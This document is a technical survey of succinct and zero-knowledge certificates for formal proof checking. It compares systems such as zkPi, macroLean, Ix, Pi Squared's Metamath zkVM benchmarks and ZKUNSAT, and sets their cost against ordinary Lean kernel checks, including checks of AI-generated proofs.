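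If Lean's logic is consistent and its kernel is correct, the kernel will never accept a proof of a contradiction, however long a prover searches for one. Users of a certificate give up this guarantee for the sake of its short length. Complexity theorists have good reason to think that no system could offer comparable savings for every claim in NP and remain sound against provers with unlimited computing power.

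### Certifying the check instead of the search

Micali had mathematical theorems in mind, and by "true" he meant derivable in a given theory. He remarked that we may convince ourselves of a mathematical statement after a few months of hard work, yet may not find in a lifetime an explanation that a verifier with limited attention can follow. His certificates don't require such an explanation. The prover runs any program that establishes the statement, records the history of the run, and encodes that history as the proof, which Micali concedes "will not be insightful".

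Once somebody has found a formal proof of a Lean theorem, certifying the kernel's check of that proof takes much less computation than certifying a search through possible proofs, because the prover would have to encode every failed attempt in the search. In Kilian's formulation, which suits this case, the prover holds a witness, here the formal proof, and shows that the checking program accepts it. The verifier needs the statement and the program but never receives the witness.

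### One run through a virtual machine

A zkVM is a virtual machine that outputs a succinct argument that a program ran correctly, so it applies these ideas to ordinary software. In *microLean and macroLean*, an MIT course project, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used the zkVM SP1 to certify runs of nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust. They call the resulting system macroLean.

They first compiled nanoda to instructions for RISC-V, a simple processor design. This is done once, before any theorem is checked. They changed the checker only slightly, removing the code that prints expressions and the option to check declarations in parallel, which SP1 does not support. For each theorem, a program outside the virtual machine exports the proof with `lean4export`, converts the text file to a compact binary form, and passes this to the virtual machine with its SHA-256 hash. The virtual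 machine then runs the checker on this input and records an execution trace.

An execution trace is a table with one row for each instruction the processor carried out. Its columns hold the position in the program, the kind of instruction, the numbers that went in, and the number that came out. Each kind of instruction becomes a set of polynomial equations that its row must satisfy. Consider addition on a processor with 32-bit registers, where sums wrap around at 2³². If a and b go in and c comes out, the equations are

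c + 2³²·k = a + b and k(k − 1) = 0,

where k is an extra column that the prover fills in. The second equation forces k to be 0 or 1. For a = 4,000,000,000 and b = 500,000,000, the prover enters c = 205,032,704 and k = 1. Further equations confine c to 32 bits. The field must be large enough that the sums don't wrap around in it too, or else the system has to split each number into smaller pieces.

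Since a row may hold any instruction, the table also has a column for each kind of instruction, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Multiplying the addition equation by the entry in the addition column makes the equation constrain only the rows that hold an addition. Other equations connect neighbouring rows, for instance by requiring the position in the program to advance by one instruction unless the current instruction is a jump.

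Memory needs separate treatment because the processor may read a value that it stored a million rows earlier. Here too, the prover can add a sorted copy of the list of memory accesses. Babai and colleagues used a sorting network to connect the two lists in 1991, but *zkPi*, by Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, describes a test that needs less computation. It treats each entry as a number and compares the product of (xᵢ − r) over one list with the product of (yᵢ − r) over the other at a random r. If the lists differ in more than their order, the products agree with probability at most n/|F|, where n is the length of the lists. The test takes a number of multiplications proportional to n, while the smallest known circuit without randomness takes on the order of n log n.

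The prover now turns each column into a polynomial, as with the doubling record 1, 2, 4, 8, where the rule was that R(x) = P(x + 1) − 2P(x) is zero at 0, 1 and 2. This is true exactly when R is a multiple of Z(x) = x(x − 1)(x − 2), so the prover can supply the quotient, which is the constant 84 in the field with 101 elements. At the random point x = 10, R is 82 and Z is 13, and 84 × 13 = 82 modulo 101. For the false record 1, 2, 5, 8, dividing R by Z leaves a remainder, and any low-degree polynomial the prover supplies as the quotient will fail this check for most choices of x.

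The remaining steps follow Kilian and Micali. The prover evaluates the polynomials at many more points than the trace has rows and commits to the values with hash trees. It derives the random points by hashing those commitments, opens the values there, and shows that the tables have low degree. Cryptographers call this kind of certificate a STARK. Wang and colleagues' STARKs for three elementary theorems were between 2.66 and 5.62 megabytes, far larger than the proofs themselves.

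### Certifying the verification

Verifying a certificate is also a computation, so the prover can shorten the certificate by a technique cryptographers call recursion. A STARK verifier computes hashes and evaluates equations over a finite field, which takes much less work than a long checker run. The prover runs this verifier itself and produces a second certificate, which shows that the prover knows a STARK that the verifier accepts. It then throws the STARK away and sends only the second certificate.

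For the second certificate, SP1 provides the STARK verifier as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications, with 27.6 million constraints. A different argument system, PlonK, certifies that circuit. PlonK needs a lot of computation per constraint but produces tiny certificates. In macroLean, the final certificate is about 4 kilobytes for all three theorems. This step also hides the proof. Without it, macroLean's certificates are not zero-knowledge, even though the "zk" in "zkVM" stands for "zero-knowledge".

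Recursion can also combine certificates. A prover that cannot hold a long trace in memory can cut it into segments and certify each one separately. The prover can make these certificates in parallel on different machines. It then makes a single certificate for the entire run, which certifies that all the segment certificates passed verification and that each segment starts in the state where the previous one ended.

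### A circuit for the rules of the logic

A zkVM certifies every instruction that the checker executes, including those that read the input, allocate memory or make attempts that fail. For instance, a checker comparing f(a) with f(b) may first try to show that a equals b, and unfold the definition of f only if that fails. If f ignores its argument, the failed attempt was unnecessary, but its instructions are still in the trace and the prover has to encode them.

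For zkPi, Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh instead designed a circuit for the rules of Lean's type theory. The prover first runs a type checker outside the circuit, at ordinary speed, and writes down the inferences that led to the result. The circuit then confirms that each inference follows from the ones it cites, without running a type checker itself.

Let f and g be functions from natural numbers to natural numbers, and let a be a natural number. To show that f(g(a)) is a natural number, the prover first lists the types of f, g and a. It then infers that g(a) is a natural number, and from this that f(g(a)) is too, adding each conclusion to the list. Both inferences use the rule for function application, which the kernel also applied to `And.intro`. Each entry points to the earlier entries it relies on. If several parts of the proof need the same inference, the list includes it only once.

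The circuit only has to compare each entry with a rule, because the prover has already chosen which rule to use, which definition to unfold and when to stop. Such advice from the prover can reduce the work in even a simple arithmetic test. To show that a number x in a field with p elements is not zero, a circuit could compute x^(p−1), which is 1 for every nonzero x, but this takes on the order of log p multiplications. If the prover supplies a number i with i·x = 1, the circuit needs only one multiplication, since no such i exists for x = 0. In the field with 101 elements, 29 shows that 7 is not zero because 29·7 = 203 = 2·101 + 1, which equals 1 in the field.

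Writing out the inferences also avoids a problem with recursive programs. A circuit has a fixed shape, so it can't skip parts that a given proof doesn't use. If a type checker can call itself twice at every level, a direct translation to depth 30 would need room for more than a billion calls, even for a proof that uses ten. A flat list needs only one slot per inference. Because the shape is fixed, each slot must still contain the equations for every rule it might have to check, which takes 1,638 constraints in zkPi. Laufer and colleagues moved one simple and frequent kind of inference, which renumbers variables, to a separate list where each slot takes only 282.

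The hand-built circuit avoids the processor and the checker's wasted steps, but someone has to design equations for every rule of the logic. Laufer and colleagues left out several features of Lean, including quotient types and some kinds of inductive types, so proofs that depend on these can't get a certificate. They also have to fix the maximum number of inferences, terms and other items when they generate the circuit. The zkVM let Wang and colleagues use an existing checker for all of Lean, and their certificates cover whatever that checker accepts.

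### The exact claim

Whichever route the prover takes, the claim has the same form:

*There is a proof p such that this checker accepts p for the statement with this hash.*

In macroLean, "this checker" means the compiled program whose hash serves as the verifying key, a short value the verifier needs to check certificates. If a prover runs an altered checker that accepts everything, the verifying key will be different. The verifier can compile the published source and compare the keys.

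The hash of the statement has to cover the proposition and every definition and axiom it depends on. Otherwise, the prover could put an altered definition or a false axiom in the hidden input. The verifier should compute the hash from its own copy of the statement and compare it with the hash in the certificate. In zkPi, the theorem, axioms and inductive types are public inputs, so the verifier supplies them directly.

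When a hash stands in for the statement, it is not enough to know that there is an input the checker accepts. Infinitely many strings have the same hash, and one of them might be a different statement that does have a proof. Succinct arguments used for this purpose therefore satisfy a stronger condition, knowledge soundness, which means that an efficient procedure can extract an accepted input from any prover that reliably produces valid certificates. If that input contained a different statement with the same hash, the prover would have found a collision. Provided that nobody can do this, the input contains a proof of the intended statement.

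macroLean's certificates are more specific than this general form. Besides a value that represents the theorem statement, they make public the number of declarations and the hash of the whole input file, proof included. They therefore refer to one particular file, and anyone who guesses the proof can confirm the guess by exporting it and comparing hashes.

If the input file contains everything the theorem depends on, the certificate covers a full check. A prover can also list earlier theorems as axioms and certify only the new proof, so the result is conditional on those theorems. Laufer and colleagues note that zkPi already allows this when the earlier theorems are public, and they suggest recursion for private ones.

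### What grows with the length of the proof

For a checker run of t steps, Micali requires the prover's time to be at most polynomial in t. The certificate's length and the verifier's time depend on t only through its number of digits. Going from a billion steps to a trillion makes the record a thousand times as long but adds only ten binary digits to t. In a hash tree over a table a thousand times as long, each path has ten more hashes, which add 320 bytes.

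In practical systems, the prover's time and memory grow slightly faster than linearly with the number of constraints, so long proofs require a lot of both. Recursion keeps the certificate from growing. In macroLean, a longer checker run makes the STARK slower to produce, but the circuit for the final step stays the same size. zkPi does not use recursion, but its argument system produces a 240-byte certificate for every theorem.

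Verification time can vary even when certificate size is constant. Laufer and colleagues describe zkPi's verification time as independent of proof length, yet they measured 0.15 seconds for their smallest example and 25.81 seconds for their largest. The verifier must also do work outside the cryptographic check, such as translating the theorem and the public declarations into the circuit's input format. In any system of this kind, the verifier must at least read or hash the statement.

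## Systems that certify runs of a proof checker

Most people who have built systems to certify checker runs wanted to keep a proof secret more than they wanted to save the verifier's time. Their measurements reflect this priority, because they usually report how long the prover and the verifier took, but only macroLean compares those times with an ordinary check of the same theorem.

### zkPi

zkPi, which Laufer and colleagues completed in 2024, was the first system to produce succinct certificates for Lean proofs. They had in mind a company that can prove in Lean that its proprietary program is safe, but whose proof tends to reveal how the program works. The company could publish the executable program, the safety theorem and a certificate of a few hundred bytes, and keep the source code and proof private.

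One of their test cases does this on a small scale. They defined a Lean type for programs that take a list of numbers and return a list with the same numbers and no repetitions. The type specifies what a correct result is, so every program of that type is correct. The certificate shows that its maker has such a program without revealing the program.

Laufer and colleagues call zkPi's written-out list of inferences a materialized inference tree. The length of this list largely determines how much computation a certificate takes, and much of the design is meant to shorten it. Before the prover writes the list, a simplifier evaluates the proof and the statement as far as it can. For the theorem that A ∧ B holds exactly when B ∧ A does, simplification cut the exported proof and statement from 154 terms to 54, and the inferences from 479 to 300.

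The circuit also handles variables differently from Lean's kernel. The kernel applies a function by copying its body with the argument in place of the variable, and it discards the copy when it no longer needs it. Discarding the copy saves no memory in a circuit, because the most efficient kind of circuit memory is read-only and keeps everything until the end. zkPi instead keeps a list of what each variable stands for. The same inference made with two different lists would then count as two inferences, even if it used none of the variables that differ, so Laufer and colleagues let an inference drop the variables it doesn't use. For one family of proofs they constructed, this reduces the number of inferences from order n² to order n.

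They timed six theorems. The setup column covers generating the circuit and its keys.

| Theorem | Constraints (millions) | Setup | Proving | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B if and only if B ∧ A | 0.54 | 63 s | 23.28 s | 0.15 s |
| The degrees in a graph have an even sum | 1.22 | 159 s | 58.72 s | 0.43 s |
| De Morgan's law | 1.70 | 229 s | 85.10 s | 0.26 s |
| Pigeonhole principle | 4.33 | 664 s | 235.70 s | 0.96 s |
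| Removing repetitions from a list | 24.38 | 6,282 s | 1,499.51 s | 10.92 s |
| Insertion sort | 48.62 | 19,920 s | 2,967.25 s | 25.81 s |

For the largest example, proving took 49 minutes and setup took five and a half hours. A user can run the setup once and use the circuit for many theorems, but the circuit must be large enough for the longest of their proofs. The prover must then do the work for the whole circuit even when a proof is short.

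Laufer and colleagues wrote these six proofs for the purpose. They used their own definitions of addition, subtraction and equality to keep the proofs small, and took some basic facts as public axioms, such as the transitivity of "greater than or equal to". The times are therefore for short proofs that assume part of what a full check would examine.

Theorems from existing libraries were a harder test. Laufer and colleagues sampled about 1,000 theorems from Lean's standard library and 1,000 from mathlib, and gave zkPi half an hour for each on a cloud machine with 8 cores and 64 GB of memory. It produced certificates for 57.9% of the standard-library theorems and 14.1% of the mathlib theorems. In the successful runs, proving took at most about four and a half minutes, because setup used almost all the rest of the half hour.

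Running out of memory was the most common cause of failure, at 54.5% of the mathlib sample and 18.5% of the standard-library sample. Another 8.1% and 16.9%, respectively, ran out of time. Most of the other mathlib failures were theorems that use quotient types, which zkPi does not support. These failures made up 20.5% of the mathlib sample and 2.2% of the standard-library sample. Even if zkPi supported quotient types, some of these theorems might run out of memory. The samples come from Lean 3, an older version of the language, and date from when mathlib had about 100,000 theorems, well under half its present number.

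Many proofs were too large because zkPi proved each theorem from first principles. A kernel keeps a table of lemmas it has already checked, but each zkPi certificate had to cover the proofs of all the lemmas behind its theorem. If a thousand theorems use the same lemma, the prover has to process that lemma's proof a thousand times. Storing a repeated inference only once helps within a single theorem, but not between theorems. Proving each theorem from first principles does mean that each certificate covers a full check.

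Automated tactics made the proofs even larger. Laufer and colleagues compared two proofs that if "a or b" is true for Boolean values a and b, at least one of them is true. The proof that used `simp`, Lean's general simplification tactic, needed 4,060 inferences, and the one without it needed 741. At 1,638 constraints per inference, that is about 6.7 million constraints against 1.2 million. Judging by the table above, the proof with `simp` would take more than four minutes to certify, and the other about one minute. A kernel checks both so quickly that few users would notice the difference.

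### microLean and macroLean

Wang and colleagues built two systems in 2026 as a student project for an MIT course and tested both on three very small theorems. One of them, microLean, supports only part of Lean's logic, as zkPi does. Its type checker, about 100 lines long in its first version, runs in Lurk, a programming language that can output a succinct argument for any program written in it. microLean lacks so many of Lean's features that the students could not translate existing Lean proofs automatically, so they designed their own notation and rewrote the proofs by hand.

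Lurk was the main obstacle. Its bugs made it crash consistently on more complicated proofs, and it sometimes ran out of memory, apparently because it stores the equivalent of the whole execution trace. The students then wrote a second checker whose running time grows only linearly with the length of the proof, but they still couldn't certify that the square root of 2 is irrational.

macroLean, which uses the zkVM SP1, accepts all of Lean. Its certificates cover the theorem's dependencies as well as its own proof. For the theorem that n + m = m + n for all natural numbers, Wang and colleagues report these figures:

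| Method | Producing the certificate | Checking | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean, no certificate | – | 2.6 ms | 61 KB (the proof) |
| microLean | 66.91 s | 576 ms | 3.5 MB |
| macroLean without zero-knowledge | 120.34 s | 134.74 ms | 5.62 MB |
| macroLean with zero-knowledge | 957.10 s | 276.10 ms | 4.05 KB |

The proving overhead, the time to produce a certificate divided by the time of the check it certifies, is about 46,000 for macroLean without zero-knowledge and 368,000 with it. These ratios may not hold for larger theorems. For the smallest of the three theorems, which says that ¬¬¬A implies ¬A, Lean took 1.2 ms and macroLean took 11.88 s without zero-knowledge, an overhead of about 9,900. When a check lasts only a millisecond or two, fixed steps such as starting the program can take up much of that time. With zero-knowledge, most of the proving time goes into the final step, which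 took 14 to 17 minutes for each theorem.

The verifier does not save time either. Verifying a certificate takes 52 times as long as Lean's own check, or 106 times as long with zero-knowledge. The 4-kilobyte certificate takes twice as long to verify as the 5.62-megabyte one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that running the Lean checker directly would be faster, and that the main benefit of their systems is zero-knowledge. They add that the short certificates are smaller than the Lean proofs. That is true for two of the theorems, but the proof that ¬¬¬A implies ¬A is 3 kilobytes and its certificate is 4.05 kilobytes.

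The comparison could be different for large theorems. Verification with zero-knowledge took between 274 and 292 ms for all three theorems, and it should take about as long even when the proof check itself takes minutes. The students encountered no obstacle to certifying larger theorems with macroLean except its slowness, but they did not publish measurements for any larger theorem.

### Ix

The most ambitious project is *Ix*, from Argument Computer, which also develops Lurk. Its developers want software to carry short certificates of its formal properties, which users could verify without installing Lean and running a check themselves. For example, a compiled program could come with a certificate that the compiler translated it correctly, or a new version of a blockchain client could come with a certificate that it meets the published specification.

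Ix first translates Lean code into its own format, which identifies each definition by a hash of its content and stores variable names separately. It then runs a type checker on the translated code. The developers write the checker in Aiur, a small programming language that compiles to circuits for STARKs. Like zkPi, Ix avoids simulating a processor, but its developers can write the checker as an ordinary program, as in macroLean, instead of laying out a circuit by hand.

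According to the project's page, a user can verify a certificate of about one kilobyte in under 100 milliseconds, whatever the size of the Lean program. The page extends this claim to a single certificate for all of mathlib, which has roughly 2 million lines. These figures are projections. The same page describes the software as pre-alpha, says nobody should use it for any purpose, and lists the type checker for the proving system as not yet released.

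The page also explains how Ix might fit a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Fermat's margin. Fermat's Latin note, in which he complained that the margin was too small for his proof, has 262 characters, and one kind of certificate takes up 256 bytes. Ix can't certify the theorem yet because it accepts only complete proofs, and the Lean formalization still contains `sorry` placeholders. The developers would also need one more circuit to compress the STARK to 256 bytes.

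The theorems that Ix's developers use for routine measurements are much smaller. In June 2026, the developer samuelburnham chose seven items for regular timing in *ci* (2026), a change to the project's automated tests. They include the commutativity of addition and the associativity of joining arrays, both from Lean's core libraries, and three items from mathlib: the definitions of the factorial and of coprime numbers, and the fact that a prime is at least 2. The developer chose them because they run easily on a machine with 128 GB of memory. A run on another theorem, about extracting part of two joined vectors, ran out of memory while the checker was executing, before proving began.

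The same change reduced the memory needed to check a mathlib statement from about 100 GB to about 10 GB by loading only the definitions that the statement uses. The project's page now uses the vector theorem as its example of proving on a graphics card, so later versions may handle it, but the page gives no timing. Benchmark results are on a separate public dashboard, and the tests are mainly meant to catch slowdowns between versions. None of these measurements is for a certificate covering a large part of mathlib.

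### Metamath proofs in seven virtual machines

Metamath is a much simpler proof language than Lean. Its checker does little more than substitute expressions for variables and compare the results. It has no definitional equality, a feature that can make a short proof take a long calculation to check. The company Pi Squared uses Metamath for proofs about program runs, such as a transfer of digital tokens. It generates a mathematical proof that the program produced a given result, then certifies a Metamath check of that proof so that blockchain users can accept the result without repeating the run. Pi Squared's *zkVM Benchmarking* blog describes the aim as validating "mathematical proofs of on-chain transactions".

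Pi Squared's *Benchmarking of π² ZK Metamath checkers* (2024) compares seven zkVMs on 1,225 Metamath files. Some files contain small lemmas from standard Metamath databases, and others contain proofs about runs of a token-transfer program. Five of the zkVMs used the same checker code in Rust, which makes their results easier to compare. Pi Squared had to write separate checkers for Cairo and Lurk. The machine had a 32-core processor, 248 GB of memory and four graphics cards (GPUs), and each run had a 15-minute limit. The table gives proving times in seconds for four of the files. File size is in tokens, the symbols of the Metamath text.

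| zkVM | 39 tokens | 1,786 tokens | 73,862 tokens | 258,135 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP1, with GPUs | 0.69 | 0.76 | 3.47 | 10.15 |
| RISC Zero, with GPUs | 0.97 | 1.37 | 13.53 | 52.44 |
| SP1, processor only | 7.26 | 34.86 | 133.15 | 456.79 |
| RISC Zero, processor only | 3.14 | 33.90 | 276.44 | failed |
| zkWASM, with GPUs | 33.08 | 76.55 | 351.66 | failed |
| Jolt | 2.04 | 12.09 | failed | failed |
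| Cairo | 0.91 | 110.23 | failed | failed |

"Failed" means the run exceeded the time limit or the available memory. Lurk ran out of memory on a 6,249-token file, much as it later did for the MIT students. Nexus, the seventh zkVM, took 512 seconds on the 39-token file.

For SP1 with GPUs, the longest file had more than 6,000 times as many tokens as the shortest but took only 15 times as long, because most of the time in a small run is fixed overhead. Between the two longest files, the time grew roughly in proportion to length. Length isn't the only factor, since a 6,249-token file about a program run took SP1 almost exactly as long as the 1,786-token lemma, both with GPUs and without.

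On the longest file, SP1 was 45 times faster with GPUs. Pi Squared used a newer version of SP1 for the GPU runs (January 2025) than for the others (November 2024), so the hardware doesn't account for all of the speedup. The GPU runs also produced a more compact kind of certificate, which takes extra work. Wang and colleagues suggest using GPUs to speed up macroLean's slow final step, and these results make a large gain plausible.

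Verification with the compact certificates took the same time for every file, about 0.09 seconds for SP1 and 0.015 seconds for RISC Zero. Without recursion, SP1's verification time rose from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds. Pi Squared does not report how long its checker takes outside a zkVM, so readers cannot calculate the proving overhead from its data. It also does not report the size of the certificates in bytes. The results are almost two years old, and several of the zkVMs were in early development at the time.

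Pi Squared has also designed a specialized circuit for its proofs, described in *ZK Proof Generation*. A proof is split into blocks, each with premises and conclusions, and every premise must be a conclusion of another block. The circuit can check the blocks in any order or all at once. A sound version also needs a rule against circular reasoning, since two blocks could otherwise supply each other's premises. Pi Squared claims that the circuit is up to 1,400 times faster than a zkVM but gives no measurements to support the figure. Some gain is likely, because the circuit doesn't have to simulate a processor's instructions and memory.

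### Secret proofs that a formula has no solution

Much of the work on checking proofs in zero-knowledge concerns the logic used by SAT solvers, which is simpler than Lean's or Metamath's. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. Engineers use these solvers to look for faults in chips and programs. They write a formula that can be true only if a fault can occur, so they want the solver to report that no values work. Modern solvers can also produce a proof that this answer is correct.

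The proof is a sequence of clauses, each a list of alternatives such as "x or y". One rule, resolution, derives new clauses from old ones. For example, it derives "y or z" from "x or y" and "not x or z", because x is either true or false. If the sequence reaches the empty clause, which has no alternatives, the formula has no solution.

ZKUNSAT, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks these steps without revealing them. It encodes each clause as a polynomial whose roots stand for the alternatives. Suppose that x has the number 1, "not x" 2, y 3 and z 4. The two premises then become (X − 1)(X − 3) and (X − 2)(X − 4), and the conclusion becomes (X − 3)(X − 4). The step is valid if

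- (X − 1) times the conclusion is a multiple of the first premise, and
- (X − 2) times the conclusion is a multiple of the second premise.

The prover commits to the polynomials and supplies the missing factors, here X − 4 and X − 3. The verifier can confirm the products without seeing the clauses.

ZKUNSAT keeps the proof secret but does not save the verifier any time. The prover and the verifier go through the proof step by step, so the verifier's work grows with the length of the proof. They exchange messages throughout, and the method does not produce a certificate that the prover could publish.

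Laufer and colleagues compared ZKUNSAT with zkPi on the pigeonhole principle, which says that if n + 1 pigeons share n holes, some hole contains at least two. ZKUNSAT was faster for a fixed number of pigeons, but it needs a new resolution proof for each n, and the length of these proofs grows exponentially with n. Lean can express the principle for all n in one theorem, and zkPi certified that theorem in 236 seconds. Each step takes more computation in a more expressive logic, but the whole proof can be much shorter.

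The latest improvement to ZKUNSAT is *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, September 2026), which traces the system's heavy memory use to the way it splits up proofs. SAT solvers often combine many resolution steps in one line and write down only the final clause. ZKUNSAT also needs every intermediate clause, and the prover has to commit to each one and keep it in memory.

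Checking the combined lines directly would save memory but would reveal how many steps each line has. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore rewrite the proof so that every line has exactly k steps. They split long lines, and they pad short ones by resolving a clause with itself. This padding passes the test above because the conclusion can be the same clause. With k = 16, a line of 20 steps becomes two lines with 32 steps in total, and a line of 3 steps becomes one line with 16. The prover stores far fewer clauses but carries out more steps.

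They tested this on 510 proofs, limiting the prover and the verifier to 32 GB of memory each and the running time to about seven hours. The first row is the original ZKUNSAT.

| Steps per line | Verified | Out of memory | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 | 290 | 0 |
| 3 | 276 | 234 | 0 |
| 5 | 317 | 193 | 0 |
| 16 | 357 | 146 | 7 |
| 32 | 339 | 121 | 50 |

With 16 steps per line, the method verified 62% more proofs than the original. It also reached the original's total of 220 with less than a quarter of the peak memory. Users have to choose k before they look at the proof, because a choice that depends on the proof could reveal something about it. They should not run the protocol on one proof with several values of k for the same reason.

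The 510 proofs come from a 2002 SAT solver competition. Karthikeyan and colleagues chose this set partly because newer competitions produce much larger proofs, and even fewer of those would fit in memory. Ordinary checkers can handle these larger proofs, and for modern proof formats they can check a proof faster than the solver found it.

Karthikeyan and colleagues also describe ZK-ProVer, a non-interactive alternative based on STARKs. It greatly reduces verification time and communication, but in some tests it needed up to ten times as much memory as ZKUNSAT. The prover's memory has therefore been a major limit for SAT proofs as well as for zkPi and Ix.

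### The measurements side by side

The systems ran on different hardware and different proofs, so the table below is not a ranking. A dash marks a figure missing from the work described above. The microLean check time is for Lean's own version of the theorem.

| System and test | Ordinary check | Proving | Verification | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPi, smallest example | – | 23.28 s | 0.15 s | 240 bytes |
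| zkPi, largest example | – | 2,967.25 s | 25.81 s | 240 bytes |
| microLean, n + m = m + n | 0.0026 s | 66.91 s | 0.58 s | 3.5 MB |
| macroLean without zero-knowledge, n + m = m + n | 0.0026 s | 120.34 s | 0.13 s | 5.62 MB |
| macroLean with zero-knowledge, n + m = m + n | 0.0026 s | 957.10 s | 0.28 s | 4.05 KB |
| Ix, all of mathlib (projection only) | – | – | under 0.1 s | about 1 KB |
| Pi Squared, SP1 with GPUs, 258,135 tokens | – | 10.15 s | 0.09 s | – |
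| Pi Squared, RISC Zero with GPUs, 258,135 tokens | – | 52.44 s | 0.015 s | – |
| ZKUNSAT with 16 steps per line, SAT proofs | – | up to 25,000 s (time limit) | during the same exchange | none |

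## What full checking costs

Certifying a checker run takes thousands of times as long as the run itself, so the value of a certificate depends on how long people would otherwise spend on full checks. For most formal mathematics, including a recent AI proof of a famous open problem, a full check takes seconds or minutes. It takes much longer when a proof contains a long calculation or the record of an exhaustive search.

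### Whole libraries

Lean Kernel Arena is a website that runs Lean proof checkers on a common set of files and times them. When Breitner (2026) reported on it in February, it had five checkers. By 28 November 2026 it listed 36, counting variants of the same checker separately, and 25 of them accepted all of Mathlib.

The Mathlib export is the largest file in the Lean Kernel Arena. According to the Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, it is 5.9 GB and 112.1 million lines long. Lean's official kernel checks it in 33.7 minutes and uses 9.9 GB of memory. The fastest checker, a Rust program named nano-lean, takes 63.0 seconds and uses 5.0 GB.

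These figures are in "virtual CPU time". The Arena counts the instructions a checker executes and divides by a fixed rate of 6 billion per second, so that the machine's speed doesn't affect the result. The official kernel's 33.7 minutes therefore correspond to about 12 trillion instructions. The actual elapsed time can be shorter if a checker spreads its work over several processors, or longer if it often waits for data from memory, since the instruction count doesn't include time spent waiting.

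The table compares Mathlib with three smaller tests. The official kernel's figures come from Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, and the nano-lean times are calculated from the ratios the Arena publishes.

| Test | File size | Official kernel | Its memory use | nano-lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| std (Lean's standard library) | 557 MB | 1.85 min | 0.9 GB | 6 s |
| cslib (a computer science library) | 2.3 GB | 9.43 min | 3.5 GB | 23 s |
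| navier-stokes-euler | 1.5 GB | 11.2 min | 2.5 GB | 16 s |
| mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB | 63 s |

The half hour needed to check Mathlib depends mostly on which checker is used. In 2024, Carneiro reported that Lean4Lean, then the only other complete checker for the current version of Lean, was 20 to 50% slower than the official kernel. In the Arena, Lean4Lean is 20% slower than the official kernel on Mathlib, but 19 other entries are now faster. These results come from a round that was still in progress, and results from different rounds aren't really comparable, according to the Arena. Nano-lean gave the right verdict on all 247 tests with an agreed answer, so its speed doesn't come from skipping work in a way that would change those verdicts. A faster checker also shortens the run that a certificate would have to cover.

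At these speeds, download time and memory can matter more than checking time. Downloading the uncompressed Mathlib export at 100 megabits per second would take about eight minutes, longer than nano-lean takes to check it. On a small machine, memory could be the tighter limit. Of the checkers that accept Mathlib, kefir uses the least memory, at 2.5 GB, and takes 5.68 minutes.

### A proof by ten thousand agents

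The navier-stokes-euler test gives an idea of the resources needed to fully check a major theorem proved by an AI system. Its name matches OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, a repository of Lean proofs about the equations of fluid flow, so the test file is very probably an export of that repository.

The main theorem in the repository concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids with viscosity. For every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. This answers one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Another theorem shows a similar breakdown without any external force in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

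OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on the order of 10,000 AI agents, working at the same time, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages between agents and about 130 billion output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then needed 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

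The official kernel checks the exported file in 11.2 minutes. Lean's exporter normally includes everything a theorem depends on, so this time should cover the library theorems as well as the new ones. It is about 1% of the 17 hours that OpenAI spent on formalization and verification, and the search before that took far more computation. The check takes about 4 trillion instructions, or 31 for every token the agents produced on the problem.

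Producing one token takes far more than 31 instructions. As a rule of thumb, a language model performs two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses. If OpenAI's model used 100 billion parameters per token, which is only an assumption, producing the agents' output took about 2.6 × 10²² operations, more than six billion times the kernel's instruction count. Even if this estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the kernel's share of the computation is negligible.

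A kernel can check a formal proof of this size within minutes, but people are taking longer to understand the written version. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), published two weeks after the announcement, reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought the manuscript could help the field after "some serious re-writing". Quanta Magazine attributes confidence in the result to the Lean check.

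### Where a prover's time goes

The company Logical Intelligence has published figures for a larger set of proofs, from its own tests of its AI system Aleph on PutnamBench, a benchmark of 672 problems from an American university competition, translated into Lean. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that the system had solved all of them by August 2026.

| Per problem | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
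|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 min 30 s | 6 h 9 min | 69 h 29 min |
| Cost | $0.09 | $73.98 | $1,468.74 |
| Calls to Lean | 4 | 2,538 | 37,061 |
| Lines in the final proof | 7 | 924 | 7,598 |

The costs include failed attempts. The company first budgeted $100 for each problem and raised the limit in later runs for those still unsolved.

It doesn't publish kernel times, but we can estimate them from Mathlib. The official kernel checks Mathlib's roughly 2 million lines of source code in about 2,000 seconds, or a thousand lines per second. At that rate, an average Aleph proof takes just under a second to check, compared with six hours to find. All 672 proofs have about 620,000 lines in total and would take ten minutes, plus half an hour for Mathlib if the verifier has not checked it before. Proofs by AI systems may use more automation per line than Mathlib does, which would make them slower to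 check. Even if they took ten times as long per line, the average check would take less than ten seconds.

Aleph uses Lean much more than this during the search, because it tests its attempts in Lean. It averages 2,538 calls in six hours, or one every 8.7 seconds, and each call includes elaboration. If every call had sent the kernel a complete proof of average length, the kernel would have run for about 40 minutes of the six hours. The true figure is probably much lower, because many calls must have failed during elaboration, when a tactic couldn't close its goal, leaving no complete proof for the kernel to check.

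The same applies when a company trains a model to write proofs. If the training uses Lean's results, Lean has to check every attempt, including the many that fail. Checking 10 million attempts at 8 seconds each would take 80 million seconds of processor time. That is two and a half years on one processor, or about 22 hours on a thousand, because the attempts are independent. This is a real expense, and developers can reduce the load with faster elaboration or more processors. A succinct certificate wouldn't help, because the company runs Lean itself and would also have to make each certificate, which would take thousands of times as much computation as the check.

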